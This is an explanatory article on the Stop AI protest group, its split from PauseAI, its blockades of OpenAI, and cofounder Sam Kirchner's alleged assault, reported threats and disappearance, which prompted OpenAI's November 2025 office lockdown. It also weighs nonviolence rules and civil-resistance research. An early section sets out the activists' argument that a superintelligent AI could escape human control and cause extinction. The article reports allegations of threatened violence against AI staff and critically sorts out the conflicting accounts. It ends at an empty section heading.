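# The November 2025 Stop AI cofounder episode and the OpenAI office lockdown

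## Stop AI and its founders before November 2025

In November 2025 Sam Kirchner, a cofounder of the San Francisco Bay Area protest group Stop AI, allegedly punched a colleague, said he had given up on nonviolence, and disappeared. On 21 November OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, told its San Francisco staff to stay inside because of a threat it believed he had made. WIRED's *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices* (2025) first reported the lockdown. Stop AI expelled and publicly disavowed him. He carried out no known attack and was still missing in July 2026. The episode matters because Stop AI warned that AI companies might soon kill everyone but asked its members never to use force, and one of its founders had apparently stopped accepting the commitment to nonviolence.

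### Superintelligence, a pause and a ban

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Arguments about it usually treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), a more loosely defined milestone, as a step towards it. Stop AI's written proposal to governments defines AGI as an AI more intelligent and more economically productive than any single human in every domain. The fear is that an AI better at AI research than the best human researchers could design its own successor, which could design a better one, and that people would soon share the planet with something far more intelligent than they are. If it developed a goal incompatible with human survival, even without hating anyone, people would probably lose, as many less intelligent species have lost to people. Kirchner made this argument often. "If we lose control of it, it will very likely cause human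 extinction," he told Campbell (2025), in *SF protesters warn of 'human extinction' with AI's increasing intelligence*.

Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Morgan (2026), writing in *UnHerd*, recalls that in 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind put the risk of extinction on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Stop AI members often cite Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, who has spoken of a 20 per cent chance, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* (2025). In an October 2024 press release, the group itself put the chance that AGI would cause human extinction above 99 per cent, arguing that nobody can prove, by experiment or mathematics, that an AGI will never want something fatal to us.

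That is a strange inference, and Remmelt Ellen, one of the group's own organisers, called it "a reasoning leap" in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024). Ellen tried to fill the gap by arguing that any complex system eventually fails and that there are limits to how far anyone can control a machine that keeps modifying itself. Ellen added that machines do well in temperatures and chemicals that kill people, so over time the versions that spread would be the ones that remade the world to suit themselves. These steps concern the very long run, and Ellen thought that AGI within a year made "no sense". The press release therefore combined the near-certainty of one argument with the urgency of another. A commenter under the post warned that readers would check the 99 per cent figure, find that only a fringe held it even among people worried about AI, and dismiss the group.

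The absence of a safety proof is a stronger argument for caution, because if a system could kill everyone, its builder should have to show that it is safe. Most campaigners in this area accept some version of this argument, but they disagree about what should happen if someone does show that a system is safe.

PauseAI, the larger protest group from which Stop AI split, wants a halt that could one day end. Holly Elmore, who leads its American organisation, called for "a global, indefinite pause on frontier development of AGI until it's safe" in VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI* (2024). Kirchner, who was at the same protest, did not want anyone to build AGI at all. In October 2025, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute organised a statement that falls somewhere between the two positions, with Hinton and Prince Harry among its signatories.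 It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work can proceed safely and controllably, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported.

Stop AI thinks there can never be assurance that AI is safe, so a pause until AI is safe would amount to a permanent ban. Kirchner also had a reason to oppose AGI even if it were proven safe. He told VentureBeat that an AGI able to do everything for everyone would take away the meaning people find in work, and he preferred research on whole brain emulation, which means running a copy of a human brain on a computer.

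In its proposal, Stop AI asked governments to destroy every neural network trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, roughly the number used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, and then to lower the limit to 10^12. A laptop can perform that many in seconds, so the lower limit would cover almost every neural network in use. Stop AI preferred a fast phase-out to a slow one because, it wrote, "infrastructure collapse is better than human extinction".

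### The split from PauseAI

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, runs PauseAI US as a separate organisation. Kirchner was then protesting under the name No AGI, which had begun as an informal hashtag, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* (2025). On 12 February 2024, he and PauseAI US held a joint protest of dozens of people outside OpenAI, against both AGI and the company's new work for the Pentagon.

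Kirchner, who was 27 when he disappeared, had come to the Bay Area from Seattle. KQED describes him as a former electrical engineering technician and neuroscience student. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and persistent critic of both groups, writes in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* (2025) that Kirchner had also delivered food for DoorDash and spent four months in a homeless shelter.

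He met Guido Reichstadter through PauseAI. Reichstadter was eighteen years older, had a degree in physics and mathematics, had worked as a jeweller for two decades, and had much more experience of protest. In 2022 he went on a two-week hunger strike over climate change outside the offices of the mayor of Miami-Dade County, and that June he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. He left two teenage children in Miami when he moved west to campaign against AI. By Morgan's account, a wish to use methods that PauseAI did not allow drew the two men together.

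*Direct action* is protest that interferes with its target, for example by blocking a door, instead of only appealing to officials or the public. *Civil disobedience* means openly breaking a law, without violence and accepting arrest, to make a moral or political point. Sitting in front of a company's entrance until the police come is both. PauseAI offered marches and pickets, and a march with a permit is neither direct action nor civil disobedience. Because a blockade brings protesters up against guards, staff and police, it depends heavily on *nonviolent discipline*, the degree to which members of a movement refrain from violence even when provoked or losing.

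Elmore told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that Kirchner and Reichstadter were pushing for illegal protests and that she "kicked them out" because of it. In a November 2025 statement that appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum beside WIRED's report, PauseAI US similarly said that its leaders had refused to let the two men do things like chain themselves to OpenAI's doors, and that Stop AI existed because of that refusal.

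The founders attributed the split to a difference in ambition. Kirchner said in a 2024 press release that PauseAI might look radical to "AI people and techies" but did not look radical to the general public, and that stopping AGI altogether would not either. In the founders' account, PauseAI was too polite for an emergency, so they left to do what they thought was needed. Accounts differ on whether they quit or Elmore expelled them, but agree on the cause, and neither side has suggested that violence was a factor. Both groups said from the start that they rejected violence. The split's lasting effect was to bring the people most willing to go to jail together in a small organisation of their own.

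Stop AI then fell out with most of its natural allies. Transformer reports that in February 2025 a Stop AI protester climbed on stage at an effective altruism conference and called a speaker a murderer. Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that funds much AI safety work. In April a protester shouted through an event with Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent scientists warning about AI. Stop AI also attacked Eliezer Yudkowsky online, although he has campaigned against building superintelligence for years.

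### Members, money and blockades

Stop AI was tiny. Weiss-Blatt cites the technology news site The Register, which counted four full-time members in Oakland and about 15 part-time volunteers around the Bay. The group was not a registered nonprofit and lacked the wealthy donors who support much of the field. When asked about money on X, it replied, with some swearing, that it was poor. It did have some kind of common fund, since control of it became part of the November quarrel. The core members shared a house in West Oakland, had no day jobs, and recruited by handing out bright red flyers and inviting people to meetings.

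Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than forty years, met the founders at a protest over Palestine and began attending meetings. She told Morgan that for her the campaign was "really about being anti-establishment", so not everyone in the group had joined because of the extinction argument.

The group drew its methods from Gene Sharp, the American political scientist whose 1973 book *The Methods of Nonviolent Action* catalogues tactics such as sit-ins, "nonviolent obstruction" and "seeking imprisonment". The group also looked to Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, two British climate groups that had blocked roads and buildings.

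Stop AI based its plan for winning on research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, which it summarised as showing that peaceful movements very often win once 3.5 per cent of a population takes an active part, and succeed about twice as often as armed ones. In the United States 3.5 per cent is about 12 million people, and Stop AI had perhaps twenty. As the group itself described it, the finding also concerned overthrowing tyrannical governments, not persuading an elected one to outlaw a technology. Britain had agreed to stop issuing new oil and gas licences when far fewer than 1 per cent of Britons had joined Just Stop Oil's campaign, which made that campaign look like a more hopeful precedent. But Labour had put that promise in its 2024 manifesto, and it is hard to say how much the blockades contributed.

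Stop AI held its first blockades in the autumn of 2024. According to its notice for the trial that followed, Kirchner and Reichstadter blocked the road outside one OpenAI building on 12 September, then the entrance of another on 24 September and 21 October. Under the plan Ellen posted before the October action, protesters would sit in front of the gate, go to jail, and return to sit down again each time they were released, until a court held them in custody. The press release claimed that a small group doing this at offices and data centres "could very easily stop" AGI. Ellen described it more modestly, as a way to make trouble for OpenAI and draw public attention while a much broader coalition formed.

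The best-documented blockade took place on 22 February 2025 at OpenAI's headquarters on Third Street. Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that the group would lock the doors and invited bystanders to join "this act of civil disobedience". Reichstadter ran a steel chain through the door handles and padlocked it, and several people sat down in front. OpenAI called 911. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business* (2026), officers told the protesters they could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, and when they refused, police cited them and cut the chain. KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* (2025) reported three arrests. The offices were closed that Saturday, so the chain is unlikely to have slowed any work on AI. The blockade was more effective as publicity, and it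 added to the criminal charges the group had wanted from the beginning.

Stop AI wanted them because of the *necessity defence*, in which defendants admit breaking the law but argue that they did it to prevent a greater harm. Climate activists had tried this defence with mixed results. Ellen wrote that if a jury accepted it, the group might be free to keep blocking OpenAI, and that even if the group lost, twelve ordinary people would hear the extinction argument.

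### The autumn of 2025

The trial was first set for 6 January 2025 and was repeatedly postponed. Weiss-Blatt gives 20 October as the first day before a jury, but KQED reported in December that the defendants were still awaiting trial, so the case cannot have got far.

On 3 November, a man from the public defender's office walked on stage at the Sydney Goldstein Theater in San Francisco and served Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a subpoena, a legal order to appear as a witness. Altman was on stage with the basketball coach Steve Kerr at the time. Stop AI claimed credit on X and said that a jury "of normal people" would hear about the extinction threat for the first time in history. Altman's lawyers fought the order, and a court quashed it in December, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). Kaufmyn's lawyers hoped to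 issue it again, but a jury convicted her in 2026.

Accounts differ on when and how Reichstadter left Stop AI. Morgan writes that he left in August 2025 "amid internal disputes". Stop AI said in April 2026 that it had removed both founders during 2025, but did not explain why it removed Reichstadter. The public could not easily have noticed his departure. On 1 September he began a 30-day hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic, another leading AI company, and he remained a co-defendant with Kirchner and Kaufmyn, so reporters continued to associate him with Stop AI for months.

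On 28 October, members elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, known as Yakko, who had joined only in June. He had earlier quit his job and lived on the street for a time, trying to drop out of a system he thought bankrupt. He was drawing closer to the Catholic church when a priest advised him to look for community. He went to see what Stop AI was like and ended up living with its three core members. Hall wanted the group to focus less exclusively on extinction and to sound more hopeful, a change Kirchner disliked.

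Some weeks before Kirchner vanished, Hall described the household to a reporter for KALW's *Finding faith in the fight against artificial super intelligence* (2026). "We get into arguments, we fight," he said, attributing this to stress and to members agreeing on little beyond preventing extinction. He added that some of them lost hope, which came out as frustration or despair. People in many small campaigns could say the same, so the interview should not be read as a forecast. By mid-November, one founder was gone, someone who had been a member for five months was leading the group, and Kirchner was facing trial, with a hearing due on the morning of 21 November.

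## What happened from 16 November 2025 onward, and which accounts conflict

Almost everything the public knows about the five days before the lockdown comes from what two Stop AI members, Hall and Kaufmyn, told Kaitlyn Tiffany for her Atlantic article *The Strange Disappearance of an Anti-AI Activist* (2025). Stop AI had already given a shorter version in a statement on X on 22 November. Tiffany could not reach Kirchner, so his own account is missing. Hall was both the man Kirchner allegedly hit and the new leader whose approach Kirchner disliked. His involvement is no reason to disbelieve him, but it makes it important to note which facts depend on him alone.

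### From the quarrel to the last contact

On Sunday 16 November the group met to plan a demonstration. Hall and Kaufmyn told Tiffany that Kirchner disagreed with the others about the wording of some of the demonstration's messages, and that he grew so upset the meeting fell apart. He walked out, saying he would go ahead with his idea alone. Hall thought the group's doubts about Kirchner's gloomier messages had made him feel "betrayed and scared".

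That evening, according to Hall, Kirchner confronted him and demanded access to the group's funds. Hall told Tiffany that Kirchner's demeanour had made him worry about what the money might be for. He said that he refused and that Kirchner then punched him several times in the head. Kaufmyn did not see this happen, but she went with Hall to the hospital, where staff examined him for a concussion. Hall later showed Tiffany his emergency room discharge form.

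The form is good evidence that Hall went to hospital, but not of who hit him. The evidence that it was Kirchner is Hall's word and Stop AI's claim that Kirchner admitted it. In its 22 November statement, most of which Techdirt reprinted, the group wrote that it met Kirchner later on the day of the assault, and that he "accepted responsibility" and agreed to acknowledge publicly what he had done. Hall gives a slightly different timing, saying that an apologetic Kirchner talked to him on Monday morning. There may have been two conversations, or the group may have been imprecise about the timing of a fight that took place late in the day.

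Hall remembered Kirchner as sorry but torn on Monday. Hall said Kirchner was exasperated by how slowly the movement was going and did not think nonviolence was working. "I believe his exact words were: 'The nonviolence ship has ..." Hall told Tiffany. Nearly every later report repeats that remark.

Later writers usually leave out "I believe", and some change when the remark was made. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) places it directly after the punches and before the apology, while Goldman places Kirchner's reported suggestion of abandoning nonviolence within the dispute itself. The timing matters because a remark made the next morning, by a man who was already apologising, is harder to blame on anger than one made during a fight. But Hall is the only person known to have heard it. Stop AI's statement mentions "statements" renouncing nonviolence, but gives no examples and does not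 identify anyone else who heard them.

The remark is also vague. It contains no target, weapon or plan, and people in this movement define violence differently. PauseAI counts property damage as violence, so a person could give up on nonviolence in PauseAI's sense without meaning to hurt anybody. Stop AI's members did not know which meaning Kirchner had in mind, and people writing about him now don't know either.

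Hall and Kaufmyn said that members, worried about what Kirchner might do, called the San Francisco police at this point, and that nothing came of the call. For the next few days the group dealt with the matter privately. Kirchner could not remain a member after the alleged assault, but the situation seemed manageable. It is unclear exactly when Stop AI expelled him, because it announced this only on 22 November, after he had gone.

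Members last had contact with him on the evening of Thursday 20 November. The group wrote that, up to then, it had not believed that he posed an immediate threat, or that he had a weapon or the means to get one.

### Friday 21 November

Shortly before 4 am on Friday, Kirchner posted on X, "I am no longer part of Stop AI." He did not mention the assault or give a reason, so he could have been resigning or acknowledging that the group had thrown him out. Police received an emergency call later that morning, about seven hours after the post. Wilkins writes in *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat* that Kirchner posted "just before" the lockdown, which makes the post sound like a prelude to an attack.

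Kirchner should have been on the steps of San Francisco Superior Court at 8 am. Stop AI had invited reporters to hear him, Kaufmyn and Reichstadter speak there about the blockade case, along with their lawyers and some AI experts. Weiss-Blatt found the invitation and described it in Techdirt. It quotes Kirchner as saying that the defendants had a "legal and moral obligation" to stop OpenAI from developing superintelligence, and that letting the company continue amounted to allowing the murder of people he loved and of everyone else on earth. Stop AI was therefore still presenting him as a spokesman when it wrote the invitation, but it is unclear whether that was before or after Sunday's quarrel.

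He did not appear at the hearing that morning, and a judge issued a *bench warrant*, an order to arrest someone who failed to appear in court. The San Francisco Standard, a local news site, later confirmed this. The warrant was not a charge for making threats and was unrelated to the alleged assault.

His absence alarmed the other members, who went to his home in West Oakland and found it unlocked and empty. Ellen wrote that Kirchner had left his laptop and phone behind. His bicycle was gone and, according to Morgan, his camping gear was too. Tiffany called the place an apartment and Stop AI called it his "residence", and it is unclear whether this was the house the core members shared.

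Members then contacted the police again and warned several AI companies that they did not know where he was and that he might be dangerous. Munene reported in *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Office After Activist Threat Raises Alarm* that at around 11 am the police received a 911 call about a man allegedly making threats near an address on Terry Francois Boulevard, close to OpenAI's main office. WIRED reported that police radio traffic named the suspect and included a claim that he might have bought weapons.

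OpenAI told its San Francisco staff that day to stay inside. An employee wrote on the company's Slack that a Stop AI activist had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees" and had been to its San Francisco premises before. Munene called this a "credible threat". A senior member of OpenAI's own security team was more guarded, writing that there was "no indication of active threat activity" and that the assessment was continuing. The Slack messages are reliable evidence of what OpenAI believed that day, but they don't show who had told the company or exactly what Kirchner had said.

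WIRED did not name the activist when it broke the story. Stop AI did so the next day, in the statement that disavowed him.

### Whether he wanted the money for a weapon

The most damaging version of the quarrel over funds appeared within days in City Journal, a magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. It attributed to Stop AI the claim that Kirchner had assaulted a member who refused to let him buy a weapon with the organisation's money. If that were true, he would have been preparing for violence five days before he vanished, and would have told a colleague about it.

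Stop AI wrote that Kirchner assaulted a member "who refused to give him access to funds". It said separately that his behaviour and his statements about nonviolence had made the victim fear that he might get a weapon. City Journal merged Kirchner's request with Hall's fear. Hall's account to Tiffany also suggests that Kirchner did not ask for money to buy a weapon, since Hall would not have had to wonder what the money was for if he had just been told. Morgan, writing three months later, also says only that Kirchner asked for access to the funds.

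A more ordinary explanation, which nobody has confirmed, is that Kirchner wanted the group's money for expenses such as banners, printing and travel. He had left the planning meeting a few hours before the demand, saying he would carry out his own idea for the demonstration. None of these accounts includes a reason from Kirchner himself. The weapon request should be treated as an error unless better evidence emerges.

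City Journal also changed who was supposedly at risk, which matters for deciding whom to protect. Stop AI had worried about "employees" of companies pursuing superintelligence, but the magazine described a possible assassin targeting the leaders of American AI companies.

### Whether he threatened to kill people

The claim that Kirchner made an explicit threat comes mainly from an internal San Francisco police bulletin, which warned that he could be armed and dangerous and drew on what callers had told police on 21 November. The wording changed considerably as the claims were retold. The San Francisco Standard reported the callers' claims on 2 December, and Tiffany gave a more detailed version two days later. Other articles then retold both versions, including Futurism's *Anti-AI Activist on the Run as Police Warn That He's Armed*, which relied on Tiffany's article.

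| Date | Who made the claim | What Kirchner allegedly wanted or threatened |
|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2025 | An OpenAI employee on Slack, quoted by Wilkins | He had "expressed interest" in physically harming OpenAI employees |
| 22 November | Stop AI, quoted by Techdirt | He wanted access to funds, and his victim feared he might get a weapon; the group knew of no specific threat |
| Late November | City Journal | He wanted to buy a weapon with the group's money |
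| 2 December | Callers to the police, in the San Francisco Standard | He threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people" |
| 4 December | Callers to the police, in The Atlantic | He threatened to buy high-powered weapons and kill people at OpenAI |
| Early December | Futurism | He threatened to "shoot and kill" OpenAI employees |
| February 2026 | Stop AI members, in Morgan | They knew of no specific threat |

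Some of these differences come from careless retelling. Futurism reported a threat to buy weapons and kill people as a threat to shoot them. Its headline also said he was armed, when police had said only that he "could be". The article describes him as "on the run and hiding from police", but later reports that his friends thought he was probably lying low because he felt hurt and embarrassed. Nothing in these accounts establishes that he bought a weapon.

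The conflict between the callers and Stop AI is more serious. The callers said Kirchner had threatened murder, but the group's leaders, who had dealt with him all week, wrote one day after the calls that they were "unaware of any specific threat". Knowing who the callers were helps show how far the two accounts can be reconciled.

### Who rang the police, and whether he was near the office

Tiffany wrote that Kirchner's "compatriots" made a series of 911 calls. Hall and Kaufmyn said the group contacted police on both Monday and Friday. Morgan mentioned only one call, in which a member said Kirchner could pose a threat to people at AI companies, and treated it as the cause of the lockdown. Kahan (2026), writing for the Israeli news site ynet and drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, also wrote that OpenAI acted after Kirchner's friends in Stop AI went to the police. It therefore seems very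 likely that the alarm began with Stop AI and not with a stranger who had met Kirchner in the street.

It is still unclear who used the words "murder people". None of these accounts names anyone who heard Kirchner make the threat, or links it to a particular caller. OpenAI could also have called the police after Stop AI warned it, as could someone outside both organisations.

If members of Stop AI made the calls in the bulletin, then people from the same small group told the police on Friday that Kirchner had threatened to kill, and told the public on Saturday that they knew of no specific threat. A misunderstanding could explain this if a frightened caller described what Kirchner might do, the person taking the call recorded it as something he said he would do, and police copied that into the bulletin. The group had told the police it was worried about danger to AI developers, and its members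 feared he might get a weapon.

But "several offices" and "high-powered weapons" are very specific details for a misunderstanding to produce. Perhaps one member had heard more from Kirchner than Hall had, and whoever wrote the statement did not know it. The recordings of the calls would probably settle the matter. Until someone publishes them, the threat is a serious allegation from unidentified people, and it would be wrong to report it as Kirchner's words or to dismiss it because Hall's group did not repeat it.

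City Journal wrote that it remained unclear whether the 911 call was about Kirchner at all, and Wilkins was unsure whether Kirchner was the activist behind the threats. The police radio traffic that WIRED described removes most of that doubt, because officers were using the suspect's name, and Stop AI's warnings that morning were about the same man.

It is unclear whether he was near the office, because none of these reports quotes anyone who saw him there. Munene's description of a man making threats near Terry Francois Boulevard sounds like a sighting, but it drew on Citizen, an app that maps emergency calls. If the callers were Stop AI members who had just come from an empty flat in Oakland, across the bay, the address was probably where they feared he would go. The Slack message saying he had been on OpenAI's premises referred to earlier visits, which OpenAI would already have known about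 because he had helped to blockade the office.

The documents include a hospital form from after the alleged assault, a post on X about Kirchner's departure from Stop AI, a warrant for his absence from court, and Slack messages showing alarm at OpenAI. None of them directly records the alleged assault. Two people described the quarrel over wording. The demand for money, the punches and the remark about nonviolence come from Hall's account, with some support from the group's claim that Kirchner accepted responsibility. What Kirchner intended when he left home is unknown.

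### The search

Kirchner's friends told Tiffany in early December that they had looked for him every day. Kaufmyn suspected he was camping somewhere, as did Sorgen, an older activist who had sometimes urged him to tone things down. The missing bicycle and camping gear support that guess, at least for the first days. Ellen was less hopeful and wrote, "I hope he's alive." Stop AI had called him a possible danger "to himself or others" in its statement, and in a separate post it asked him to let the group know he was all right.

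The things he left behind, including his phone, don't show whether he wanted to be alone in the woods or meant to harm himself or somebody else. Friends said he had been under great strain and often talked about the possibility that AI would kill his sister. They worried mainly about his safety, while the police bulletin focused on the risk to OpenAI's staff.

On 2 December the San Francisco Standard reported that police were still looking for him. A week later SFGate, another local news site, described a "grueling search". By 11 December the Standard had turned to a broader question in an article headlined *Can you fight the AI apocalypse without losing your mind?* Kaufmyn later told Morgan that she thought the article put the question well.

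The case has since returned to the news mostly because of other events, and each retelling has introduced new errors. In April 2026, a 20-year-old man allegedly tried to firebomb Altman's home. PauseAI and Stop AI both said he had never been a member, and Goldman reported no connection between him and Kirchner, but the attack led reporters to revisit the November lockdown. Goldman noted then that Kirchner was still missing.

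Kirchner disappeared in November, before the police bulletin warning that he might be violent. Gazetteer SF wrote in 2026 that he had vanished in December, after the warning. That order makes it look as if he fled from the police, which nothing in the chronology supports, since by Hall and Kaufmyn's account Monday's call to the police had produced no result.

The same Gazetteer SF report covers a press conference Stop AI held on the steps of City Hall on the first day of Kaufmyn's trial. No one in the group had seen Kirchner since November. When a reporter asked about him, Kaufmyn turned to the camera streaming the event. "Sam, if you're watching this, please reach out to us," she said, adding that they were worried about him and that everyone could learn from past mistakes.

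The latest dated reports on his status are from July 2026, nearly eight months after he disappeared. The Wall Street Journal covered the disappearance again on 11 July, in *The Hard-Line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI*, and two days later Kahan still called it mysterious.

The blockade case went ahead without him. According to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026), Kaufmyn was convicted of trespassing and interfering with business, began a seven-day jail term on 14 August, and was probably the first person jailed for a protest against AI.

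## Writing a rule of nonviolence and making it hold

Long before the quarrel of 16 November, Stop AI wrote in its proposal to governments, "We will never turn violent," and promised to condemn anyone who did. It kept the second promise by condemning Kirchner within a day of the lockdown. The first was harder to keep because it depended on how other people would behave, and the proposal neither defined violence nor made anyone responsible for enforcing the rule. A group that makes such a promise has to decide exactly what it forbids and how to hold people to it, including its founders.

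### Injury, property and blocked doors

The narrowest rule forbids injuring people or threatening to. Nearly everyone who calls a protest nonviolent accepts that rule, but people disagree about whether it should also cover property damage. Some activists argue that a window cannot be hurt, and that calling both property damage and injury "violence" hides the difference that matters most. They have a point about language, since English has no other everyday word for using force on people.

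For a protest group, though, the broader definition is safer. A fire meant for an empty building can kill a cleaner. Guards are usually allowed to use reasonable force to protect property, so an attack on a door can quickly become a fight. The public will also call burning an office violent, however carefully activists define the word, and many people will blame the whole movement.

PauseAI counts property damage as violence. Stop AI's policy reportedly does too, although its proposal does not mention property. Either rule is awkward to apply to minor damage. Morgan writes that in the summer of 2025, two Extinction Rebellion activists sprayed chalk slogans on the windows of Meta's New York offices. Chalk washes off, so a rule that treated it like arson would be hard to take seriously.

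Blockades are more difficult because they can endanger people even when nobody intends harm. When Reichstadter chained OpenAI's doors in February 2025, he hit nobody and broke nothing, but he did close off an exit. The offices were closed that Saturday, so the danger was probably small. Still, a rule against deliberate injury would not have required anyone to check whether people were inside or had another way out. PauseAI US issued a statement after the November lockdown, which the Effective Altruism Forum carried beside WIRED's report, that listed "obstructing egress" (stopping people from getting out) among the things its leaders had refused to let the two men do.

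PauseAI's rule also covers speech. Under its *Protesters Code of Conduct*, participants pledge to avoid "physical or verbal aggression" and not to provoke it in others. Stop AI was much looser about insults. According to Techdirt, its account on X called Oliver Habryka, who runs the company behind the forum LessWrong, a "pro-extinction murderer". But both groups banned talk of violence, including jokes about it.

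### The dispute over breaking the law

The groups differ most over lawbreaking. PauseAI's protesters must obey the law and follow police instructions unless these conflict with their rights or safety. PauseAI US plans its protests with the authorities and any security staff at the site, and assigns a volunteer to keep the crowd from blocking the pavement. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, told Tiffany that its protesters stand in one place and perhaps give a speech, without "preventing people from going to work or blocking the streets".

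In its statement, PauseAI US explains that it tells AI companies they are putting the whole world at risk, but wants to deliver "a moral message, never a threat". That distinction is harder to maintain when the message is so alarming. If people who say a company is about to kill everyone chain its door shut, employees, security staff and police have to guess what those people will do if the chain fails. A group that always stays within the law gives them much less to worry about.

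A legal limit is also easier to check. People can disagree about whether an action was violent, but whether a group had a permit and kept the pavement clear is usually a matter of fact. And once a group has told its members that some laws don't matter in an emergency, it has to explain why others still do. Kirchner said on a podcast in October 2024 that a criminal record "doesn't matter" if everyone is going to be dead soon. He was defending sit-ins, but the same reasoning would remove that deterrent to far worse crimes. Stop AI's proposal calls for doing "everything possible, short of violence", but it doesn't define violence and sets no other limit.

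Supporters of civil disobedience can reply that openness matters more than legality. Martin Luther King wrote from jail in Birmingham in 1963 that anyone who breaks an unjust law must do so "openly, lovingly, and with a willingness to accept the penalty". Stop AI's blockades met at least two of those conditions, because the group announced them beforehand and the protesters waited for the police and wanted a trial. People planning to hurt someone usually try to avoid advance notice, the police and a trial. King's argument fits Stop AI imperfectly, because the group did not object to trespass law and broke it only to draw attention to something else. But nothing in the known facts suggests that sitting in doorways led Kirchner towards the alleged assault.

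After the firebomb attack on Altman's home in April 2026, Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that some members were anxious about being associated with it. But Sizemore said nonviolent organising had become "all the more important" because it would "give people something other than violence to do". Mauro Lubrano, a University of Bath lecturer who has written a book on anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the nineteenth century, turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns. Lubrano said that ignoring such concerns today could push a few people towards extremes.

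Nobody can count the people who would have become violent but joined a sit-in instead, so it is hard to know how often this works. The known cases are discouraging. Kirchner had as much nonviolent work to do as anyone in the movement, and he allegedly gave up on nonviolence anyway. The man accused of the April attack had found both groups online but is not reported to have protested with either. Sizemore's argument also applies to organising in general. PauseAI could say that lobbying Congress gives people something other than violence to do, and Elmore was on her way to Washington to lobby when the attack happened.

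Sizemore's argument is strongest for people who find marches and meetings with politicians hopelessly inadequate. PauseAI's rule excludes these people. When Elmore refused to let Kirchner and Reichstadter chain themselves to doors, PauseAI kept its reputation but lost whatever influence its more cautious members had over the two men. A group that needs politicians to trust it should probably accept this drawback of a strict rule.

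Groups that break the law should also plan for what happens to members who keep doing it. Reichstadter, who was no longer in Stop AI by then, went to jail in early December 2025 for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises. Each arrest can bring tighter conditions and a heavier penalty for the next protest, so a committed member may run out of ways to act while still believing that time is short.

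The movement has not settled the question. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between the urgency of AI safety advocates and their openness to drastic measures. When the article appeared on 2 December 2026, 22-year-old Elliot Callender was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic. A hunger strike can be legal and injures only the striker, so a rule against violence and lawbreaking would not necessarily forbid it, but it can still kill a young member. A group needs to decide beforehand whether it will support a hunger strike and who may tell the striker to stop.

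### What research on peaceful campaigns can support

Stop AI's practical argument for its rule is that peaceful movements succeed about twice as often as armed ones. This claim comes from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) and an earlier article. They counted a campaign as a success only if it achieved its stated aim and clearly helped bring about that result. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent.

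Chenoweth and Stephan attribute much of the difference to the number of participants. Old people, parents and cautious people who would never join a guerrilla army will join a strike or a march. The average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 participants, some 150,000 more than the average violent one. Soldiers and officials may hesitate to obey orders to crush a crowd that size because it includes their friends and relatives.

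Very little of this transfers to a tiny group seeking a ban on a technology. The campaigns in the study were trying to bring down a government, expel an occupying power or break away from a state. OpenAI has no soldiers who might change sides. The nearest equivalent is perhaps employees resigning or refusing to do certain work, but the study did not measure anything like that.

Stop AI tried to show that the study applied to its own situation by calling the US government "tyrannical" for failing to protect people from AI. The label only makes the study sound more relevant. It is also an odd choice for a nonviolent group, because many people who reject violence in a democracy would accept it against a tyrant.

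More recent figures are less encouraging. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010, compared with about 8 per cent of violent ones. But a one in three chance will not much reassure someone who thinks everyone will die unless the campaign wins soon.

Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972, which were closer to a policy campaign than the overthrow of a dictator is. The Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 per cent in counties near nonviolent protests. To estimate the effect of violent protests in 1968, Wasow used rainfall, which keeps people off the streets but should not otherwise affect how they vote. The violence probably moved 1.5 to 7.9 per cent of white voters towards the Republicans, and it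 turned news coverage from civil rights towards crime and disorder. A single attack on an AI executive is different from a riot, and opinion on AI is not yet divided along the same party lines. Even so, the study gives campaigners a better reason than the fall of dictators does to expect violence to reduce their public support.

Research of this kind can persuade a member that violence would fail, but it is little help to someone who has concluded that everything else is failing too. Stop AI admitted in its proposal that civil disobedience "may not work either". According to Hall, Kirchner had come to much the same view. A member who thinks this way needs to believe that hurting an AI engineer would be wrong even if it helped.

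### Safeguards and the people they bound

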